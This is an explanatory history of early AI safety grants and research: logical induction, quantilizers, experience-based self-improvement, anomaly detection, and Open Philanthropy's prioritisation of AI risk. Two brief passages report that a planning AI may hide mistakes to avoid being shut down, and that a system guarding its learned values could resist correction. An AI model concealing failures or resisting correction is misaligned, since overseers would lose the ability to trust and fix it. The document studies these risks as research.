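One difficulty was size, because the robot's proof had to refer to a complete copy of Botworld, the robot's goals and the machinery of model polymorphism, all rebuilt inside the inner logic. The time this took grew faster than the number of definitions. The agent also had to run its suggester as a separate program. A verified way for a program to run new code was still a research problem, so Kumar and Fallenstein pasted the suggester's code into the agent.

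They estimated that the robot would take another four person-years. The software it relied on had already taken more than 25. After overhead, Kumar's $36,750 grant would have paid for about six months of a graduate student's time, by Open Philanthropy's estimate of the cost. But the project was meant to find out whether the details worked and how hard they were, so the four-person-year estimate was a useful result for the money. The code remained available, and the notes to *hol-reflection* credit FLI's grant.

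### Logical induction: a market in mathematical statements

Gödel's and Löb's theorems are about proof, so an agent that accepts high confidence instead of proof might avoid the obstacle. It would need to assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. People often make such judgments. In 2016, for example, mathematicians were confident that the Riemann hypothesis was true, though nobody had proved it.

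Ordinary probability theory can't represent uncertainty about the result of a calculation that hasn't been done. It requires that if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7, because a true mathematical statement is implied by any statement. A reasoner that follows this rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating it.

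Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, proposed a partial solution in which probabilities are prices. Revathi Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Benja Fallenstein*, calls it the largest result of Fallenstein's grant at that point. The market works as follows:

1. On each day n, the reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for every statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 40 cents means a probability of 40%.
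2. Traders buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader is a fixed strategy that turns each day's prices into orders.
3. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements.
4. A trader's holdings have a range of possible values, one for each assignment of "true" and "false" that the list has not yet ruled out.

A trader exploits the market if the possible value of its holdings rises without limit while its possible losses stay below a fixed amount. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader can exploit its prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time needed to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

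Suppose a program prints a new theorem every day, each theorem takes months to prove, and the reasoner always prices shares in new ones at 40 cents. A trader can buy one share, collect $1 when the theorem is proved, and then buy another. The trader never risks more than 40 cents and makes 60 cents each round, which adds up to $600 after 1,000 rounds. To stop this, the reasoner has to raise its prices for the program's new theorems toward $1. It then believes each theorem on the day it appears, months before the theorem prover confirms it.

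The rule still allows a trader to earn a limited profit while the reasoner is learning, or a large profit by risking ever larger losses.

### What follows from unexploitable prices

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues list 12 properties that researchers had wanted from such a reasoner in a shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). They designed their method to have two of these properties: a computer can run it, and traders can't exploit it. The other ten follow as consequences.

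For example, every price eventually settles. If a price kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. The final prices also obey the ordinary rules of probability. If the distant digits of π have no pattern that an efficient program can find, the reasoner learns to give "this digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%.

The reasoner can also handle statements about itself, such as "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents". Traders profit by buying if the price is clearly below 50 cents, because the statement is then true, and by selling if it is clearly above, because the statement is then false. The price therefore approaches 50 cents. Traders can't exploit the exact point where the statement switches between true and false, because the rules require their orders to change smoothly with the price.

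Two other properties are directly relevant to the Löbian obstacle. If its theorem prover is consistent, a logical inductor becomes confident that the prover will not contradict itself within any stated number of steps. This is weaker than a proof of consistency, so it does not conflict with Gödel's theorem. The inductor also comes to trust its later beliefs. If it learns that its future price for a statement will be above 80 cents, its present price should be at least about 80 cents.

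This trust can't be exact. One counterexample is the statement "my future price for this statement will be below 80 cents". If the reasoner learns that the future price will be above 80 cents, it knows the statement is false, so its present price should fall to zero. The theorem avoids this problem by giving the reasoner slightly imprecise information about its future prices.

Logical induction thus provides some of the self-trust that a purely proof-based agent can't have. But the theorem covers only a reasoner's own later beliefs, and a successor might have a different design. It also doesn't cover how to choose actions.

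### Why nobody can use the algorithm

To defeat the traders, the algorithm simulates them. It runs a growing collection of efficient trading strategies, limits how much each can lose, and searches for prices at which their combined trades gain almost nothing. This wastes a huge amount of computation, and Garrabrant and colleagues called the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm also has no method for choosing which questions to spend time on.

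A faster computer would not solve the whole problem, because the guarantees apply only in the long run and the known bounds on how soon they take effect are poor. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that changing the prices on a finite number of days does not affect whether a reasoner is a logical inductor, so a reasoner could set absurd prices for a million days and still qualify.

Fallenstein's proposal defended this kind of theory by comparing it to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's equation for rocket flight, derived in 1903, decades before anyone reached space. The comparison is only partly fair, because Tsiolkovsky's equation gives engineers a number that they can then correct for air resistance and gravity, while logical induction doesn't quantify how accurate a reasoner will be on a particular day. Logical induction does show that some kinds of self-trust are possible, which researchers had not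 known.

Theorists still use the idea. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty and builds on it to study bets that nobody can conclusively settle. Kumar and Fallenstein hoped to extend their suggester-verifier design to accept this kind of reasoning as well as proofs.

Another paper from Fallenstein's grant used Löb's theorem to show how two programs can cooperate. Suppose the programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Both will cooperate, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. To see why, let φ be the statement "both cooperate". If φ is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate, so φ is true. Since this argument can be formalized in the programs' logic, Löb's theorem implies that φ is provable, and both cooperate. Earlier versions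 assumed programs with an unlimited ability to prove things. In 2016 Andrew Critch of MIRI proved a version for programs that search for proofs only up to a fixed limit. The Future of Life Institute thought it might help researchers design an agent that could trust another agent it creates.

### Quantilizers

Reliable reasoning only makes an agent with the wrong goal better at pursuing it. Fallenstein's grant also supported Jessica Taylor of MIRI, who in 2016 proposed the quantilizer, an agent designed to optimize less than it could.

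A quantilizer needs a score for each action and a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a human employee, would choose each action. The designer picks a fraction q. The agent ranks the actions by score, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution, and chooses among them at random in proportion to their base probabilities. If q is 0.01 and the trusted source is an employee, the agent chooses from the best 1% of what the employee might do.

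*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formula for this that also covers ties. If the base probability of an action is P(a), a quantilizer picks it with probability P(a)/q if it is clearly in the top group and 0 if it is clearly outside. The probability is therefore never more than P(a)/q. Let c(a) be the harm an action does, which can't be negative. Then:

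expected harm = Σ (probability of a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (P(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × (expected harm of the base distribution)

The designer doesn't need to know what c is. The bound holds for every kind of harm, including ones nobody has thought of.

For example, suppose a company asks an employee for ways to raise sales. Once in 10,000 times, the employee would suggest a disastrous plan that costs $1 million, and the rest of the time the suggestion would do no harm. The employee's expected harm is $100. In the worst case, the disastrous plan has the highest score.

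| q | Plans the agent chooses from | Greatest chance of disaster | Greatest expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | all of them | 0.01% | $100 |
| 0.1 | best 10% | 0.1% | $1,000 |
| 0.01 | best 1% | 1% | $10,000 |
| 0.0001 | best 0.01% | 100% | $1,000,000 |

An agent that maximized the score would choose the disastrous plan every time. With q set to 0.01, the quantilizer chooses it at most 1 time in 100 and still picks a plan from the top 1%.

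*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. It also asks where a trusted distribution would come from. If employees often do something harmful, the bound allows the agent to do it even more often. The bound also offers little protection on a task nobody has faced, because there is no human behavior to copy.

Long tasks are another difficulty. If an agent quantilizes each step separately with q at 0.1, it can multiply the probability of each step by 10. A disaster that takes five particular steps could become 100,000 times as likely. The agent can avoid this by quantilizing whole plans, but then it needs a base distribution over them, which is harder to obtain.

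Researchers have taken up the idea several times. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applied it to agents whose reward signal may be wrong, but did not settle how such an agent could set its own threshold. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) cites Taylor and studies agents that aim for acceptable levels of several things at once instead of the highest possible score.

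Google DeepMind was less encouraging in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). It expected this kind of restraint to make a system much less capable in every area, and did not think the added safety would justify the loss. It described a more selective method, in which developers train a system without rewarding it for consequences beyond a certain time. This removes the incentive for long-term schemes without reducing short-term performance.

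That is a reasonable objection to using small amounts of optimization everywhere, but a close relative of the quantilizer is already common. Developers often have a language model write n answers and keep the one with the highest score. The chance of keeping any particular answer is at most n times the chance that the model writes it on one try, so the expected harm is at most n times that of a single answer. The model serves as the base distribution, so this guarantee is useful only if the model's own expected harm is low.

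### Steunebrink's case for experience

Steunebrink rejected the idea of an agent that proves its changes are safe before making them. He gave three reasons in his proposal, which Revathi Kumar (2016) reproduces in *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*. First, proofs depend on idealized assumptions that describe the real world poorly. Second, Löb's theorem causes proof-based agents to lose trust in their successors over time. Third, finding a worthwhile change that is provably beneficial requires either enormous foresight or an impossibly long search.

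He preferred what he called experience-based AI, or EXPAI. Such a system starts from a small "seed" of code written by its designers and changes itself in very small steps. Each change adds to the system and can be reversed. The system tries the change out, relies on it more if experience supports it, and drops it if not. For example, a household robot might try a new grip on a few plastic cups and use it on glass ones only after it had worked for some time.

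People would teach the system while it was still weak and its mistakes could do little harm. Steunebrink and his colleagues were working out what to teach, in what order, and how to test whether the system had understood. Depending on the results, the teachers would move on, repeat the lesson or redesign the system. Steunebrink also argued that values would have to become constraints inside the system's own simulations of the future, so that it would protect them from interference. That could be dangerous if the system had learned the wrong values, because it would resist correction.

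The objection about assumptions is the strongest, and Kumar and Fallenstein largely agreed with it. In their slides, they call proofs about AI systems "premature" because nobody has a clear specification of what the systems should do. The objection about Löb's theorem applies to agents that give each successor a weaker logic, but model polymorphism avoids that loss of trust. A suggester can search for promising changes by any method, including trial and error, but it still has to find a proof for each one.

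Testing has its own difficulties. If an agent makes 10,000 changes and each has a one in 10,000 chance of corrupting its goals, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. To be 95% sure that the risk for a single change is that low, a tester would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. Even then, the result would apply only to situations like those in the trials. If a change is later reversed, the effects of what the agent did in the meantime remain.

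A capable system might also hide its failures. At a 2016 workshop that Steunebrink listed among his activities, MIRI pointed out that a system able to plan may have an incentive to conceal mistakes that would lead people to shut it down. Good behavior during testing is then weak evidence of good behavior afterwards. A proof avoids this problem if its assumptions are true, but people can check those assumptions only by experience. Steunebrink was right that proof alone could not show a system was safe, though his own method needed a better way to handle rare and hidden failures.

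### Proof and experience since 2017

By late 2016 Steunebrink had listed three papers from that year's conference on artificial general intelligence among his publications, including "Growing Recursive Self-Improvers". AI developers have since relied far more on testing than on proof, as he recommended, but they did not adopt his architecture. Today's language models learn from enormous collections of text and large amounts of automated training, and a round of training can change billions of numbers at once. Developers can restore an earlier version, but they can't test each small change separately as EXPAI would.

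Formal proof has also received new funding. The British research agency ARIA's *Programme Thesis, Simply Stated* argues that AI agents now write software far faster than people can verify it, and proposes using AI to make formal verification faster and more widely applicable. AI systems can now write long machine-checked proofs, which weakens Steunebrink's objection about the search and means that the four person-years of work left on the Botworld robot would probably take much less effort today. But ARIA's program is mainly about checking what AI produces, which is a separate problem from an agent's trust in its successors.

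A small group still works on that problem, mostly with probabilities and expected value. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a working note that builds on a result from 2025, drops the assumption that an agent knows exactly what its future self will choose. If the agent's error about this is at most ε, rewriting itself can look better than leaving itself alone by at most ε, so the agent might still change itself for an apparent gain of that size. The error has to shrink to zero as the agent learns, in every situation its changes could lead to, and the note does not show that it will.

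## Projects on detecting failure and proving software correct

Five of the computer science grants, totaling $1,039,407, funded work close to ordinary computer science. Percy Liang at Stanford ($255,160), Tom Dietterich ($200,000) and Brian Ziebart at the University of Illinois at Chicago ($134,247) studied what happens when a system that has learned from examples encounters conditions the examples did not cover. Stefano Ermon, also at Stanford ($250,000), and André Platzer at Carnegie Mellon ($200,000) worked on mathematical guarantees.

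Developers usually judge a learning system by its average accuracy on data like its training data. *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning*, a set of slides by Liang, Steinhardt and Khani (2017) for an FLI workshop, explained why this can mislead. Even if a system is wrong in only 1% of cases, an adversary will search for those cases, and a machine that maximizes a score can end up in them without any adversary. For example, if a planner picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans and its scoring model greatly overrates 10 of them, it will probably pick one of those 10.

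### Estimating errors without the right answers

Measuring a system's error normally requires people to supply correct answers, but there may be nobody to do this once the system is in use. *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2016) showed how to estimate the error from unlabeled inputs if each input splits into three parts, or "views", that are independent of one another given the right answer.

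Suppose a hospital's system diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray, a blood test and a recording of the patient's cough. The assumption means that, among patients with pneumonia, a misleading X-ray does not make a misleading blood test any more likely, and the same is true among patients without it.

In a simplified version, each view gives its own yes-or-no diagnosis and is equally accurate for sick and healthy patients. Let a be the probability that a view is right, and let b = 2a − 1, so that b is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect test. Two views agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

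agreement between views 1 and 2 = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) = (1 + b₁b₂)/2

Suppose the X-ray and blood test agree on 74% of patients, the X-ray and cough on 66%, and the blood test and cough on 62%. Multiplying the b values in each pair then gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. For the X-ray, b² = 0.48 × 0.32/0.24 = 0.64, so b is 0.8 and the X-ray is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for the blood test and 70% for the cough. Two views would not be enough, because they give one equation with two unknowns.

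The equations also allow b to be −0.8, which would make the X-ray right only 10% of the time. Unlabeled data can't rule this out, because the patterns of agreement would look the same if "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. Steinhardt and Liang therefore assumed that the system's answers still matched the correct labels better than they would if the labels' meanings were swapped in any way.

Earlier researchers had used similar reasoning for simple right-or-wrong votes. Steinhardt and Liang extended it to measures of error that penalize a system more for confident mistakes. Their method does not assume that the data follow a particular family of distributions, or that the new data resemble the training data. Halving the uncertainty in the estimate takes about four times as many examples.

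The method fails when the views share a source of error. Three copies of a classifier that is right 60% of the time always agree with one another, so the formula gives an accuracy of 100%. Less extreme cases are common. For example, people write the digit 4 in more than one way, so different parts of the image vary together even when the digit is known. Steinhardt and Liang showed that the method can still work if the views are independent within each style of 4 and the system's outputs contain enough information to separate the styles.

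Steinhardt and Liang tested the method on images of handwritten digits that they had altered to satisfy its assumption that the three views are independent. Each image combined pixels from three random pictures of the same digit. They trained a model on 10,000 of these images, then changed the brightness of the test images by increasing amounts. The estimates stayed close to the true error. This is good evidence for the mathematics, but a hospital would still have to establish that its own three views were independent. Steinhardt and Liang called this assumption the most restrictive part of their framework.

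### Answering only when every consistent model agrees

Liang said that average accuracy is "not a good interface for AI safety" because it is unclear what anyone should do with a system that is 80% reliable (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Percy Liang*). Another paper from the grant, *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (Khani, Rinard and Liang, 2016), describes a system that returns either a correct answer or "don't know".

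The system translates questions into terms that a database can use. It learns from examples of questions and their terms, but nobody tells it which word produces which term. Suppose it has three examples:

- "area of Iowa" gives *area* and *IA*
- "cities in Iowa" gives *city* and *IA*
- "cities in Ohio" gives *city* and *OH*

If each word always contributes the same terms, "Iowa" must produce *IA* and "Ohio" must produce *OH*. But "cities" and "in" always appear together, so either could be the source of *city*. In the same way, either "area" or "of" could be the source of *area*. That leaves four models that fit the examples:

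| Source of *city* | Source of *area* | "area of Ohio" | "cities of Ohio" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cities" | "area" | *area, OH* | *city, OH* |
| "cities" | "of" | *area, OH* | *city, area, OH* |
| "in" | "area" | *area, OH* | *OH* |
| "in" | "of" | *area, OH* | *area, OH* |

The system answers the question "area of Ohio", which was not in its training data, because all four models agree. It says "don't know" to "cities of Ohio", which a person would find just as easy. If the true model is among those it considers, it can never give a wrong answer, even if an adversary chooses the questions.

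With real data there can be infinitely many consistent models. Khani and colleagues proved that the system needs to check only two, if it picks the second at random from a suitable region around the first. If those two give the same answer to a question, with probability 1 all the others do too.

They trained the system on 600 questions about US geography and tested it on 280. It gave complete answers to 59% of the test questions and made no mistakes. The best earlier system had answered 91.1% correctly, but without a guarantee. The guarantee does not strictly apply to the new system's result either, because real questions broke some of its assumptions. The lack of mistakes is therefore ordinary experimental evidence, based on about 165 answers. A system with a true error rate of 1.8% would have about a 5% chance of getting that many right.

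### How much data an anomaly detector needs

Dietterich's project was about "unknown unknowns", things a system's designers did not think to include. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, reports an early test of conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible labels and can abstain by leaving the set empty. It worked well on familiar kinds of object. When the team tested one learning algorithm on new kinds, it classified them as familiar ones with very high confidence, and this got worse as the training data grew. A deep network made similar mistakes.

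One remedy is a separate anomaly detector that raises an alarm when an input looks unusual. Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues, in *Finite Sample Complexity of Rare Pattern Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much data such a detector needs. Their detector keeps track of patterns, such as "this program reads the password file and opens a network connection". For each pattern it estimates f, the pattern's frequency divided by the frequency expected by chance. It must flag anything with a pattern whose f is at or below a threshold τ, and pass anything whose patterns all have f above τ + ε. In between, it may do either. For a finite list of patterns, it is enough to have this many training examples:

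N ≥ 2/(ε²U²) × ln(2H/δ)

H is the number of patterns, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, and U is the smallest chance frequency of any pattern. Since H is inside a logarithm, the data requirement grows slowly as patterns are added. If each pattern combines at most three yes-or-no features, going from 100 features to 1,000 multiplies the number of patterns by about 1,000, but at 95% confidence it raises the data requirement by only about 44%. Halving ε quadruples the data requirement.

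This helps explain why detectors often work well with little data. On three benchmarks with 9 to 50 features, performance leveled off after about 1,024 examples. But rare patterns are not necessarily dangerous. On one benchmark, a scoring method got steadily worse with more data, apparently because the patterns it scored as unusual corresponded poorly to the anomalies that mattered.

### A guarantee for detecting new categories

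With further FLI money, Dietterich's group turned to choosing the alarm threshold. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, use the example of a system that identifies insects in freshwater samples, some of which belong to species it has never seen. Scientists have one set of known insects and another, unlabeled set in which a fraction α are new. The detector gives each insect an anomaly score. For any score x:

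share of new insects below x = (share of mixed set below x − (1 − α) × share of known insects below x)/α

Suppose the mixed set has 1,000 insects, of which 900 are known and 100 are new. If 95% of known insects score below x, then 855 of the 900 do. If 860 insects in total score below x, the other five must be new. An alarm at x therefore catches the remaining 95 new insects, although nobody has identified any of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the known ones.

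In practice these shares are estimates, and errors in them matter more when new insects are rare. The amount of data needed for a guarantee grows roughly with 1/α², where α is the share of new insects in the mixed set. Suppose the scientists aim to catch 95% of new insects and want to be 95% sure of catching at least 90%. The theorem requires about 315,000 insects in each set if 10% of the mixed set are new, and about 35 million if 1% are. These figures are conservative. In simulations, 10,000 examples were generally enough when new categories were common.

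The guarantee covers missed detections but not false alarms, so a poor detector can meet it by flagging almost everything. On six standard datasets, between 3.6% and 26.9% of familiar items set off the alarm. The method also requires knowing α, or at least an upper limit on it, and overestimating it by one percentage point or less sometimes added more than 30 points to the false alarm rate. Liu and colleagues also assumed that future new items would come from the same source as those in the mixed set, so the guarantee does not apply to an adversary who invents something different.

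### What Ziebart, Ermon and Platzer could guarantee

Ziebart worked on the problem of training data that does not represent the cases a system will face, as when one hospital uses a model trained on another hospital's patients. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Making a Difference Annual Report* lists a paper from his group on making numerical predictions more robust to this kind of bias, and another on classifiers with stronger theoretical guarantees.

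Ermon's and Platzer's guarantees covered calculations and proofs based on a model, but not whether the model was accurate. Ermon's group developed faster ways to calculate with complicated probability models and proved limits on the error of some of their approximations. If a model of a power grid implies a 2% chance of failure, such a limit can show that the computed answer is close to 2%, but not that the model describes the grid correctly. Platzer worked on proofs about physical systems controlled by software, such as a car with automatic brakes. A paper from his grant described proof certificates that a separate program could check, so that engineers would not have to trust the software that found the proof. Such a proof can show that the car always stops in time if it moves as the equations describe, but it doesn't cover an icy road that the equations leave out. This is the difference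 between verification and validity in Russell, Dewey and Tegmark's list of research priorities.

### The workshop "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild"

On 23 June 2016, researchers working on several of these problems met at a workshop in New York, part of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. Jacob Steinhardt, Dietterich and Liang organized the workshop with Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI and Adrian Weller of Cambridge. FLI co-organized and sponsored it.

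In *CfP*, the call for papers, Steinhardt (2016) invited work on robustness to new or hostile inputs, adaptation to large changes in a system's surroundings, and monitoring, which meant giving people the tools to judge whether a system was still working and to step in if it wasn't. Participants discussed how to train classifiers that resist attack and how to prove that a learned plan obeys stated rules. They also discussed having a "red team" corrupt a system's data to find its weaknesses.

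Open Philanthropy thought the workshop had been good for field-building, though Steinhardt was one of its technical advisers. FLI's profiles of Liang and Dietterich attribute to both the opinion that "a research community is coalescing nicely around these questions", but as organizers they were hardly neutral. The workshop's continuation is better evidence. According to CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, a second workshop at the NIPS conference that year featured 29 papers, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell from Russell's group helped organize it. A third followed at ICML in 2017. The series gave people working on safety a place to publish within mainstream machine learning, which mattered to young researchers who needed publications to get jobs.

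### Did grantees relabel work they would have done anyway?

In its 2017 review of the round, Open Philanthropy said it had become somewhat more worried about projects that claimed to address safety but in practice "continue other work that the researchers would have carried out anyway". It did not name the projects. The concern combines two claims, that the research continued earlier work and that it would have happened without the grant. The papers provide some evidence about the first claim.

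Khani and colleagues' paper clearly builds on Liang's earlier research. He had worked on translating questions into database terms since at least 2011, and had built the system that scored 91.1% on the same geography questions. But a researcher who only wanted to continue that work would probably have tried to beat that score. The new system instead answered far fewer questions in return for a guarantee against mistakes, which was the subject of Liang's proposal to FLI.

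The paper on estimating errors also applied Liang's earlier methods to a new problem. Liang and a colleague had published related methods in 2013 and 2014, and Steinhardt and Liang used some of their software. The earlier work was about fitting statistical models, while the new paper used the same mathematics to estimate a model's error when conditions changed.

Siddiqui and colleagues' paper fits Open Philanthropy's concern better. It tries to explain why existing anomaly detectors work so well, and DARPA also helped pay for it. Dietterich's group had published benchmarks for anomaly detectors in 2013 and a way to explain detected anomalies in 2015. *Anomaly Detection* (Dietterich, Fern and colleagues, 2016), a set of slides, presents the new theory alongside benchmarks and explanations as part of one research program. During the first year of the grant, the group also rebuilt its old benchmarks,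 partly because reviewers had criticized an earlier draft. The 2018 work on new categories was much closer to what Dietterich had proposed.

FLI had invited research of this kind. According to GiveWell, the call sought proposals for keeping AI "robust and beneficial", and its rules favored near-term work that could be a first step toward solving long-term problems. A system that can't tell when an insect is unfamiliar is unlikely to detect when it has entered a situation its designers never considered. Dietterich had also told GiveWell in 2014, before FLI had any money to offer, that he was interested in machines that can detect the limits of their competence.

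This answers a charge of bad faith well, but it makes the second claim more plausible. If Dietterich already cared about the problem and had other funders, he might well have done similar work without FLI. The size of the grants also limited how far they could redirect a laboratory. Liang's grant, spread over three years, would have left about $72,000 a year after overhead, too little to pay for two graduate students by Open Philanthropy's estimate. FLI's money seems to have moved some existing research toward safety, more clearly in Liang's case than in Dietterich's first year. Open Philanthropy evidently still thought Liang worth supporting, since it made him a much larger grant in 2017.

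### Later research on unfamiliar inputs

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) listed handling conditions that differ from those in training as one of five practical research problems, and discussed this work on estimating errors without labels as one approach. Steinhardt and Paul Christiano were co-authors.

The exact methods were harder to apply to deep learning. Many different neural networks fit the same training data, and some would disagree about almost any new input, so a system that required unanimity would output "don't know" nearly every time. Engineers can instead train a few networks and treat disagreement as a warning, but this lacks Khani and colleagues' guarantee.

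Dietterich's group continued to improve its method. In a longer version of the 2018 paper, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues calculated how best to divide a data budget between the known and mixed sets, and tested nine ways of estimating the share of new items.

Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of both versions, had already helped develop a simple test for unfamiliar inputs to deep networks. The 2018 paper used that test to produce its anomaly scores for one set of images, so the group drew on deep learning research as well as contributing to it. Hendrycks later wrote a doctoral thesis at Berkeley called *Machine Learning Safety* (Hendrycks, 2022). Steinhardt chaired the thesis committee, and Dietterich was a member.

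## Why Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in 2016

When Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to FLI's grant round in 2015, none of its staff worked full-time on AI. By May 2016 it had made AI risk a major priority. Much of the decision rested with Holden Karnofsky, who approved Open Philanthropy's grants together with Cari Tuna. Karnofsky had founded GiveWell with Elie Hassenfeld in 2007. In 2012, he had argued that donors would probably help MIRI's mission more by withholding money from it than by giving.

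### The 2012 criticism of the Singularity Institute

By 2010, Karnofsky already thought AI carried enormous risks and benefits and deserved serious discussion, but he did not consider the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, a strong opportunity for donors (GiveWell, 2010). He explained why at length in 2012, starting with three objections to the Institute's argument.

The Institute wanted to work out a goal that matched what people want, so that a superintelligent machine could safely pursue it. Karnofsky replied that he would put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and adjust them.

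He also thought the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, scores routes and displays the best one, and the user decides whether to take it. An agent would calculate the best route and drive it. Nearly all software worked as a tool, so Karnofsky expected very capable AI to work that way too. He worried that the Institute was encouraging people to build agents.

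His third objection was that the Institute's scenario depended on too many specific assumptions. He saw a more than 90% chance that its distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

He also had doubts about the organization. It had few impressive endorsements and had done little to test its own abilities. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Some supporters told him that even a tiny chance of saving humanity justified a donation. He rejected this argument and pointed out that the Institute's leading figures did too.

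Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's director, replied that the complaints were generally either correct, especially those about past competence, or ones the Institute had not answered clearly in writing. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Institute's best-known researcher, argued that a safe tool would not be much easier to design than a safe agent, because the difficult mathematics was much the same. A system administrator reported usually giving a program the power to act once it answered a question reliably, to save time. Developers have since done the same with language models, which began by answering questions and now often carry out long tasks themselves. This supports the administrator's comment more than Karnofsky's objection.

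### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which he summarized on Open Philanthropy's blog in September 2016, describes how his thinking changed. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has experts, and that if computer scientists ignored MIRI, they probably had strong counterarguments that they weren't bothering to write down.

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on machine learning. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were uninterested in AI risk, or afraid of looking unserious, but had no particular reason for dismissing it. Then Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. Karnofsky had skimmed it beforehand, thought it made much the same case as MIRI, and would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead, it won a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell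 agreed that value alignment was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference convinced him that no established field had the relevant expertise.

Holden Karnofsky had also become less confident in his earlier argument that advanced AI could be made safer by building it as a tool that advises people rather than an agent that acts on its own. Reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build, and deep learning produced systems whose reasoning people could not easily inspect. MIRI had also become better organized.

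Karnofsky had once distrusted any project that gave people no chance to learn from trial and error. Reading about the history of philanthropy and science convinced him that people sometimes achieved a lot by reasoning from sparse evidence. He also came to see effective altruists as Open Philanthropy's natural peers and decided to give more weight to arguments they took seriously. He did not claim to be certain that any of these changes was right.

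His new reading of the experts' silence was reasonable, but they might also have said nothing because they thought the idea too weak to be worth refuting. The only way to find out was to ask them, and Open Philanthropy did this on a larger scale in 2016.

### From the second tier to the top

In March 2015 Open Philanthropy ranked biosecurity first among the global catastrophic risks it might work on. AI came in the next group, along with geoengineering and solar storms that can damage power grids. Open Philanthropy considered AI highly important, but did not know what would be left to fund after Musk's $10 million donation.

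GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015) reported that by September, after the FLI grant round, AI had become a higher priority and might justify a full-time hire. Open Philanthropy paid Daniel Dewey to survey the field and then hired him as its program officer for AI.

Open Philanthropy's 2016 plan for AI risk committed mainly staff time, not money. Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* that he hoped to recommend at least $10 million in grants for each of biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare. He set no such target for AI, but Dewey would work on it full-time, and Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead would each spend a significant part of their time on it. They accepted that this would leave them less time for choosing other causes.

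### Importance: at least a 10% chance by 2036

Open Philanthropy judged causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance meant how many people a problem affects, and how deeply. For AI, most of the importance came from the possibility of what it called transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined this roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves so much to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways:

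1. It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that people come to see as the main cause of such a transition.
2. It can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or earned more than half of its wages, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers.
3. It is itself the main cause of such a transition, for example as a form of surveillance or an autonomous weapon.

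Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would also lead to an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would lead to one of at least 1%. He wrote in a companion post that if the chance had been negligible, AI would still have been important enough to be a focus area, but he would not have given it such high priority.

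A 10% chance was enough because Open Philanthropy compared causes by expected value, and Karnofsky thought the stakes in AI were so much higher than in US policy that they more than made up for the low odds. He worried most about deliberate misuse, such as by a dictatorship, and accidents in which a capable system pursued the wrong goal. He did not think a catastrophic accident was likely overall, and he expected progress in AI to do more good than harm.

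Karnofsky's 10% estimate relied little on surveys. In the survey he considered most useful, researchers estimated the year by which there would be a 10% chance of machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. But he thought respondents had answered without careful thought, and that people who engage with such questions may be unusually enthusiastic about AI.

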